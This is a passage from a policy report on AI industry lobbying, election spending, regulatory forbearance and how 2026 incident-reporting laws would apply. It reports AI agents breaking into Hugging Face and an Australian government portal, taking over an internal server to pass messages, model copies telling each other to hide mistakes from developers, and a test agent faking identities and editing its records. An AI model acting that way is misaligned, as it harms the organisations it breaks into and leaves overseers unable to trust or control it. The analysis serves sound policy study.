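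They then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 taken at random from a collection the experts had built and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. They found 249 instances. The most common type was influence over public debate and research, followed by evasion of the law, which includes ignoring laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

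The results depend heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The experts had collected stories about capture, so their figure is bound to be high. The Reuters figure isn't a good estimate of how much lobbying goes on either, because few meetings between lobbyists and officials make the news.

Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have agreed on different labels.

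Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any law. Their list also has no entry for a company that sincerely asks for a stricter rule. The nearest is "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. Readers can use the study as a checklist of what to look for, but not to judge whether a company is sincere.

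### What lobbying reports show

US companies must disclose how much they spend lobbying the federal government. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported the figures below, in millions of dollars, from the 2026 disclosures.

| Company | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
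|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.53 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 2.22 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | 3.89 | 2.15 | 6.04 |

Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figures are not exactly comparable with those of the other two companies. All three spent record amounts on lobbying in the third quarter, when the incidents became public, but the increase had begun earlier. Anthropic had already spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

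These sums are small for such companies. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 0.01% of its revenue on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026), more than Anthropic spent in nine months.

The disclosures list the subjects that lobbyists raised. OpenAI's included security testing of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Anthropic's included export controls, children's safety online, and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. But the disclosures do not show whether a company supported or opposed a proposal, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

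### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, who apologised on the company's behalf in Sydney two years later. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should write such rules. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it.

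Anthropic took a position in between. It first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic weakened the bill, but it was also the only leading developer to negotiate in earnest.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it covered only the largest models, regardless of how risky their use was, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law, which Anthropic had endorsed.

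It is impossible to say how much companies spent lobbying on any one bill in California, because the state requires them to report their total lobbying spending and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each.

OpenAI said in Sydney that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting, yet it opposed the bill, which combined a 72-hour reporting deadline with audits and lawsuits. It may have objected only to other parts of the bill, or it may have changed its mind after the summer of 2026.

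### Attempts to bar state AI laws

Kwon's argument for federal rules is weaker because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The states therefore wrote their own laws, which much of the industry wants Congress to pre-empt, or override, with a federal one. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and its companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*.

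| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court had ruled on the administration's claims by late November 2026 |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one |
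| June 2026 | A House draft that would override state laws for three years | 203 state lawmakers objected |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

The companies wanted different things. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in exchange for working with the government, according to Exame. That June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency rule instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, still wants one national standard. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue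 that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so most of the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

The industry lost in the Senate but did better in Colorado. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although Colorado could have had its own reasons.

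In Utah, the main opponent of an AI safety bill was the White House rather than an AI company. The bill, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

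### Money in the 2026 elections

AI money also went into the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

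| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

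The official filings cover only part of the money. Leading the Future told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million by the end of 2025. But it told the news site NOTUS that it and its affiliated committees and nonprofits had raised $125 million. According to Citation Needed's tracker, some of the difference may have gone to groups such as Build American AI, an affiliate that does not have to name its donors.

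The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that $75 million of it came from Andreessen and Horowitz, who run Andreessen Horowitz, and from the Brockmans. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he gave as an individual, so his donations are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than Kwon's letter. OpenAI's staff evidently still saw his donations as connected to the company, and after they objected, he dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

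Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for one purpose can spend more of its other money on elections.

The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic congressional primary of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's money may have helped defeat a prominent supporter of AI regulation without producing a vote against regulation. Other politicians may still have taken the spending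 as a warning against writing such laws.

The win counts in the table are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In one contested race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The network also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. He won, but came out in favour of state AI rules.

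In the elections, the side that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much as its opponents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with help from Public First. This spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Some lobbying money also supported regulation, if Anthropic's stated positions are sincere.

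Opponents of regulation still have an advantage because they only need to block a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them, and President Trump could still veto the bill.

### When companies ask for rules

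In June 2026 some AI executives asked for regulation in private but said little in public. The Trump administration had just imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and pressed OpenAI to limit its Sol model to about 20 approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report in which executives called this improvised system worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. They wanted a formal process but feared that pushing too hard for one would bring more restrictions.

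The executives were probably sincere, since they spoke anonymously and had nothing to gain by pretending. But they were asking for rules that would let them release models on a predictable schedule, rather than leaving the decision to officials who could refuse without giving a reason.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published three days later, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

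Anthropic would give up more under the essay's proposal than under the June requests, because slower development would delay the products it sells. But it would have to slow down only if its rivals did too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that cares only about profit could make the same offer if it believed a disaster would ruin everyone. Rivals would also need legal cover to make such an agreement, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may arrange between themselves. OpenAI's lobbying for antitrust protection is therefore consistent with a real wish to coordinate on safety. But a few large companies that agreed to slow down might also face less competition, so a regulator would need to see the terms.

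### Do the rules suit the companies that ask for them?

The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture in 1971, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his theory to AI, where companies know far more than regulators and control most of the resources.

Large AI companies can benefit from regulation that burdens their smaller rivals. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on compliance, a company with revenue of $40 billion would spend about 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. But the recent proposals would do little to help large companies keep small ones out, because they mostly exempt start-ups. The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations,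 and Utah's heaviest duties would have applied to developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year.

A stronger objection is that a weak national law could displace stricter state ones. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on incident reporting, the duty that OpenAI and Anthropic said in Sydney they would welcome. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses the companies of warning about dangerous AI while paying lobbyists to weaken or block the rules that would make it safer. The accusation is fair for some of them, but it treats companies that took different sides on SB 1047 and in the elections as if they had acted alike.

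The industry replies that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow and can contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need for the check. He has a point, and the burden would be heaviest for small firms, but this is an argument for consistency, which Congress could also achieve by adopting the strictest state rules nationwide. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed something close to this at the same event.

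The rewritten FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and let states go further, so a company's position on it can help show whether the company mainly wants safety rules or relief from state laws. Support would be good evidence that it sincerely wants safety rules. Opposition would be weaker evidence that it wants relief from the states, because a company that wants safety rules might still prefer a single strict standard.

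### Why a regulator might hold back

Governments also have something to lose. A regulator may hold back from using its powers because acting would harm the regulator itself or the economy. This is called forbearance, and the idea comes from banking. In the early 1980s, rising interest rates made many US savings and loan associations insolvent because they had lent at low fixed rates for decades. Regulators relaxed the accounting rules and let them stay open, and many took bigger risks in the hope of recovering. Curry and Shibut, of the federal agency that insures bank deposits, later estimated the cost to taxpayers at about $124 billion.

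Closing a bank hurts its borrowers and employees. Boot and Thakor's *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) argues that it can also hurt the regulator's reputation. The public cannot observe how well a regulator supervises banks, so it may take a closure as a sign of bad supervision. A regulator that cares about its reputation will therefore delay closures even when the public would be better off if they happened at once.

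Suppose that acting now would do $1 billion of damage to the economy, and that the regulator minds the embarrassment as much as another $1 billion of damage. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that the problem goes away and a 70% chance that the damage triples and the embarrassment stays the same. Waiting then has an expected cost to the regulator of $2.8 billion (70% of $4 billion), compared with $2 billion for acting, so it should act. But if there is an even chance that someone else will be in charge by then, the regulator's own expected cost of waiting falls to $1.4 billion, and it waits. Waiting raises the public's expected economic loss from $1 billion to $2.1 billion.

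Forbearance may sometimes benefit the public as well as the regulator. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, showed that closing one bank can make depositors doubt healthy banks that the same regulator approved.

An AI regulator would face a similar choice after an incident. Stopping a developer could hurt investors and customers, and lead people to ask why nobody had stopped it before. The analogy is loose, because most governments have no AI regulator with a banking supervisor's powers. A government that declines to create such powers may have the same motives as a supervisor who declines to use them, though this is not forbearance in the strict sense.

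### The United States

President Trump said in September 2026 that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration says the reason is that it wants the US to dominate the technology. It has preferred voluntary commitments, including an accord that six companies signed that month.

The government has a lot to lose from a slowdown. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal in November, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump and his vice-president pressed the board to take him back, and it did. The episode shows how far the administration would go for one company, although it did not involve an AI incident. The Russian newspaper Kommersant mentions reports that the administration had also discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. As a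 shareholder, the government would lose money directly whenever a regulator's action lowered their share prices.

In June, however, the administration intervened, blocking or restricting three leading models within weeks, at a real cost to their developers. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, called this an overreaction by a government that had hired no experts because it had dismissed the risks. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

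The administration seems willing to restrict a particular model it considers dangerous, but not to slow the whole industry or accept binding rules. Economic interest could explain the difference, since restricting one model costs much less than a general slowdown, but a sincere belief that China would overtake a country that slowed down would lead to the same policy.

A case involving AI chips looks more like forbearance in the strict sense. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Commerce imposed trade restrictions on Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the case became a public scandal.

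### Australia

Australia's government had considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing that work until the government had checked whether existing laws were enough. The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The government's AI plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws, and the deal with OpenAI followed that same week.

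The government therefore chose not to create new powers at a time when it wanted AI investment. Its stated reason, that existing laws may already cover the harms, is reasonable. The timing suggests that it was concerned about investment, but it made the choice six months before the Medicare break-in, so the timing doesn't suggest that it was trying to protect OpenAI from the consequences of an incident.

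The Australian government's behaviour after the break-in fits forbearance less well. Publicity about the weak portal was bound to embarrass the government as well as OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still told the public five days after his office heard about the break-in, and he criticised OpenAI by name. He may have done so because he expected the company to announce the break-in anyway, as officials feared. Even then, he could have been much gentler if he mainly wanted to protect the investment.

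### The European Union

An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce costs and make European firms more competitive.

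The first reason is sound, since a company can't easily follow an unfinished standard. But it also matches Boot and Thakor's mechanism quite closely. Enforcing the duties on time would have exposed the EU's failure to get the standards written, and postponing them avoided that embarrassment. Birhane and colleagues add that technology companies have an outsized influence on the writing of such standards. If companies slowed the work, they helped create the reason for the delay. But missed deadlines are common in standard-setting and don't prove that anyone caused them on purpose.

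European governments also have their own companies to protect. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. Still, the postponement would have made little difference to the incidents of 2026. The postponed duties mainly concern high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education. Separate rules, which the EU did not postpone, cover the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

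## Incident reporting laws tested against the 2026 incidents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two laws already required frontier developers to report some incidents to a government: the EU AI Act and SB 53, the milder California law that Newsom signed in 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The Medicare break-in gave the Australian government another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age, but there is no draft to test.

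### What the laws require

The American columns below are based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
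| What counts | Four kinds of incident, three of which require death, injury or enormous damage | The same four | Four kinds, three of which require no harm | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The same as New York | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Department of Commerce | The European Commission's AI Office |
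| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary | The same, from 2028 | The same, from 2028 | Nothing automatically |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority. In California and New York, only developers with revenue above $500 million a year can be fined for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

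### Do the 2026 incidents count in California?

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
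- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

In their November 2026 paper, Lemieux and Abouzeid argued that nearly all of the incidents they studied appear to fall outside these definitions. They pointed to the narrow deception category, which has an exclusion for evaluations. They also cautioned that determining whether a given incident meets the legal thresholds requires separate legal analysis.

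The statute supports their conclusion, but the exclusion for evaluations matters less than they suggest. It appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed the tests behind the Hugging Face attack to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply to them. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending and was not being evaluated for deception.

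These incidents fall outside the law mainly because it requires injury or catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, at Services Australia or at the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. No one has reported damage close to $1 billion, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage under the law. Removing the exclusion for evaluations would therefore probably make few, if any, of the incidents reportable.

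The best candidate for a reportable incident is a less dramatic one that occurred while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the model wrote summaries of their work so that they could continue long tasks. Some summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes, and the model often followed them. OpenAI detected this through monitoring six weeks later, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. The model hid mistakes from its developer during training, so the incident fits part of the fourth category. But OpenAI could argue that hiding mistakes in ordinary tasks did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

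The deception in the UK AI Security Institute's tests fits California's definition less well. One agent created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and edited its earlier activity when challenged. The definition requires deception of the developer, and this agent was deceiving a stranger.

California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists few or no incidents, that will not mean that few occurred in 2026.

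Another part of SB 53 could cover some of the behaviour that the definition leaves out. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. If OpenAI wrote Jason Kwon's promise of immediate notice into its Californian framework, the state's attorney general could sue the company for breaking it. But OpenAI could remove the promise if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

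### New York's faster clock and the federal bill

New York copied California's four categories almost word for word, so its law would probably have excluded the same incidents even if it had been in force. Its main improvement is the deadline. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, and a developer might claim it has not discovered one until it finishes investigating. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The New York office can also write rules requiring developers to report more.

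On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that produced this version, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories but drops the requirement of death or injury from the first and third. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if it harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, correctly counts three categories that require no harm. It adds that an earlier proposal gave developers 15 days to report.

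Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and it might have had to report earlier problems before the attack began. By 27 June its staff knew that agents were using an internal server to pass messages and move around the network. If this counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over the server, so a report would have been due by 8 July at the latest. The break-in at Hugging Face began within the next few days.

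Officials might not have read the report in time or known what to do about it, but they would have had a chance to ask why OpenAI was restarting the tests.

The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers could report too little or too much. A developer could claim that it never lost control because it could have switched the agent off, although that is a weak defence if it did not know what the agent was doing. A cautious developer might report every small departure from an agent's instructions, which would make the important cases harder to find. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, so the Commerce Department would need staff who can sort serious reports from trivial ones.

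LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee, and one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it. A rival bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. These include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. The department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats.

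### The European duty

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in in which the intruder reads some files does not obviously fit any of these categories.

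The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) added deadlines to the Act's vague requirement to report "without undue delay". Companies can follow the code or show compliance with the Act another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Companies must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Each deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of the incident, and the company need only reasonably suspect that its model was the cause, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

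The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's definition does not mention them. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Whether the Act applies to tests is also disputed. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts think the exemption covers these incidents, but that a Commission official told Euronews the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes practical sense, since a break-in does the same harm whether or not the model has been released. But it would not obviously cover a break-in at an Australian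 government portal.

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission of their July incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI therefore did so within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic took at most six days. This is better than the Australian record, although the companies had reason to be more careful with a regulator whose powers were growing than with an agency that did not know it had been hacked.

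Later reporting was less consistent. Between May and July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 changes to a German wiki for software developers, using it as a noticeboard. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent an incident report about this, but would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which revealed this, notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may therefore have read the law differently rather than tried to avoid it.

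The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The July notices came before that date, while OpenAI's 29-day wait over Medicare came after it, or mostly after it if the company knew before 12 August.

The AI Office issued its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests covered security, outside evaluations and model monitoring, among other subjects. By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, while lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

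### When notice would have been due

The deadlines below are those that would have applied if every incident had counted under every law. Each runs from the date when the developer is known to have learned of the incident.

| Incident | Developer knew | EU code (5 days) | New York and FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | California (15 days) | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July | 23 July | 4 August | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
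| Medicare | By 12 August | 17 August | 15 August | 27 August | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| Anthropic, first three | 24 July | 29 July | 27 July | 8 August | Told two of the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | August, exact day unknown | 5 September at the latest | 3 September at the latest | 15 September at the latest | Told the public on 9 September |

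The Medicare notice missed every deadline, even California's generous one. The table does not show whether Anthropic reported its fourth incident late, because the company may have told authorities privately before it published.

OpenAI's explanation that it was still investigating would be a weak reason to delay a report under these laws. A first report in California needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. OpenAI could presumably have supplied those four items soon after its security team recorded the Medicare break-in. Companies that follow the European code send an initial report, updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

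None of these deadlines limits how long a company can take to discover an incident. OpenAI took up to about eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth incident. The European code comes closest to addressing this. It requires companies to look for incidents in news reports, research and public databases, and to let outsiders report them, but these measures help only if someone outside the company has noticed something.

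The larger gap is that these laws require companies to report to governments, not to victims. OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without telling Services Australia that its portal had a security flaw. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments or private companies. New York's office may choose to inform other government entities. A private company whose server an agent had entered might never hear about a report that named it, and the confidentiality rules would prevent it from requesting a copy under public records law.

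Australia could avoid this problem in its 2027 legislation by requiring developers to notify the affected organisation directly, as well as a regulator. It would also have to decide how to enforce this duty against foreign developers, perhaps through their Australian sales.

### What the maximum penalties would cost

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in the summer of 2026, and in October it sought investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The table compares these figures with the maximum penalties for failing to report one incident.

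| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Share of valuation | Cost of admission that the penalty would outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.00008% | $53,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 0.00024% | $158,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, after a year of silence | $365 million | 0.9% | 0.03% | $19 million |
| EU | $1.2 billion | 3% | 0.1% | $63 million |

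The last column uses the earlier inequality for a company that cares only about money. It assumes a 5% chance of discovery, no loss of trust if the company is caught, and a regulator that always imposes the maximum penalty. In California, the penalty would make reporting worthwhile only if admitting the incident cost the company less than about $53,000, and a developer could easily spend more than that on lawyers.

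The maximum state penalty for hiding an incident is $1 million, far less than OpenAI spent searching for past incidents. That sum would pay for two days of the search, and the company earns it in about 13 minutes.

The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would have been more noticeable. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that the sponsors meant the $1 million penalty to accumulate each day. If OpenAI had told the Commerce Department about the Medicare break-in only when it emailed Services Australia, it would have been about 26 days late and could have owed $26 million. If it had been equally late in reporting 100 incidents, and a court had treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would have been $2.6 billion. But the company would have owed nothing extra for the weeks before it knew about the break-in.

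Even a penalty of $1 million a day is small compared with the value of some deals a company might protect by reporting late. In the earlier example, a month's delay saved a company $2 billion, and it took a late charge of $1.9 billion, or about $63 million a day, to make immediate reporting cheaper.

The European maximum fine is the only one large enough to matter to shareholders. For any company with turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million, so the percentage sets the maximum for OpenAI and Anthropic. It applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which lowers the limit for a company that is growing quickly. The Commission could also impose a smaller fine, and it would have to prove that the incident was reportable.

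### Does punishment make companies hide incidents?

Buie-Moltz reported that Timothy Laseter fears companies will hide problems if disclosure leads to punishment. People who share this worry often cite aviation. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, generally does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days.

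Supporters of penalties reply that a company has little financial reason to care about harm that falls entirely on strangers. Waiting 29 days to warn Services Australia cost OpenAI nothing at the time, while the agency remained exposed.

The events of 2026 give both sides some support. Developers faced almost no legal penalty for silence, yet Anthropic notified two organisations that had not noticed its models' break-ins. OpenAI delayed the Medicare notice under much the same conditions. The absence of punishment was therefore not enough to ensure prompt disclosure, although nobody knows whether a fine would have led to faster disclosure.

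Part of the disagreement comes from treating two penalties as one. A penalty for the incident itself applies whether the company reports the incident or someone else discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a $100 million penalty adds $100 million to the expected cost of reporting but only $5 million to the expected cost of silence. The company then gains $95 million more by keeping quiet, as Laseter fears. A penalty for failing to report has the opposite effect, because the company can avoid it by reporting.

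The reporting penalties in these laws are of the second kind, so Laseter's objection applies to them only weakly. It is stronger if a report can be used as evidence of another violation. In California, for example, an incident report might reveal that a developer had ignored its own safety framework. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will always hold in practice.

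### Protecting prompt reports

Aviation's protection for people who report has limits. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must notify investigators of accidents immediately. A person found to have broken the rules within the previous five years cannot rely on the waiver. Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it discloses the problem before the FAA finds it, stops it at once and agrees to a lasting fix.

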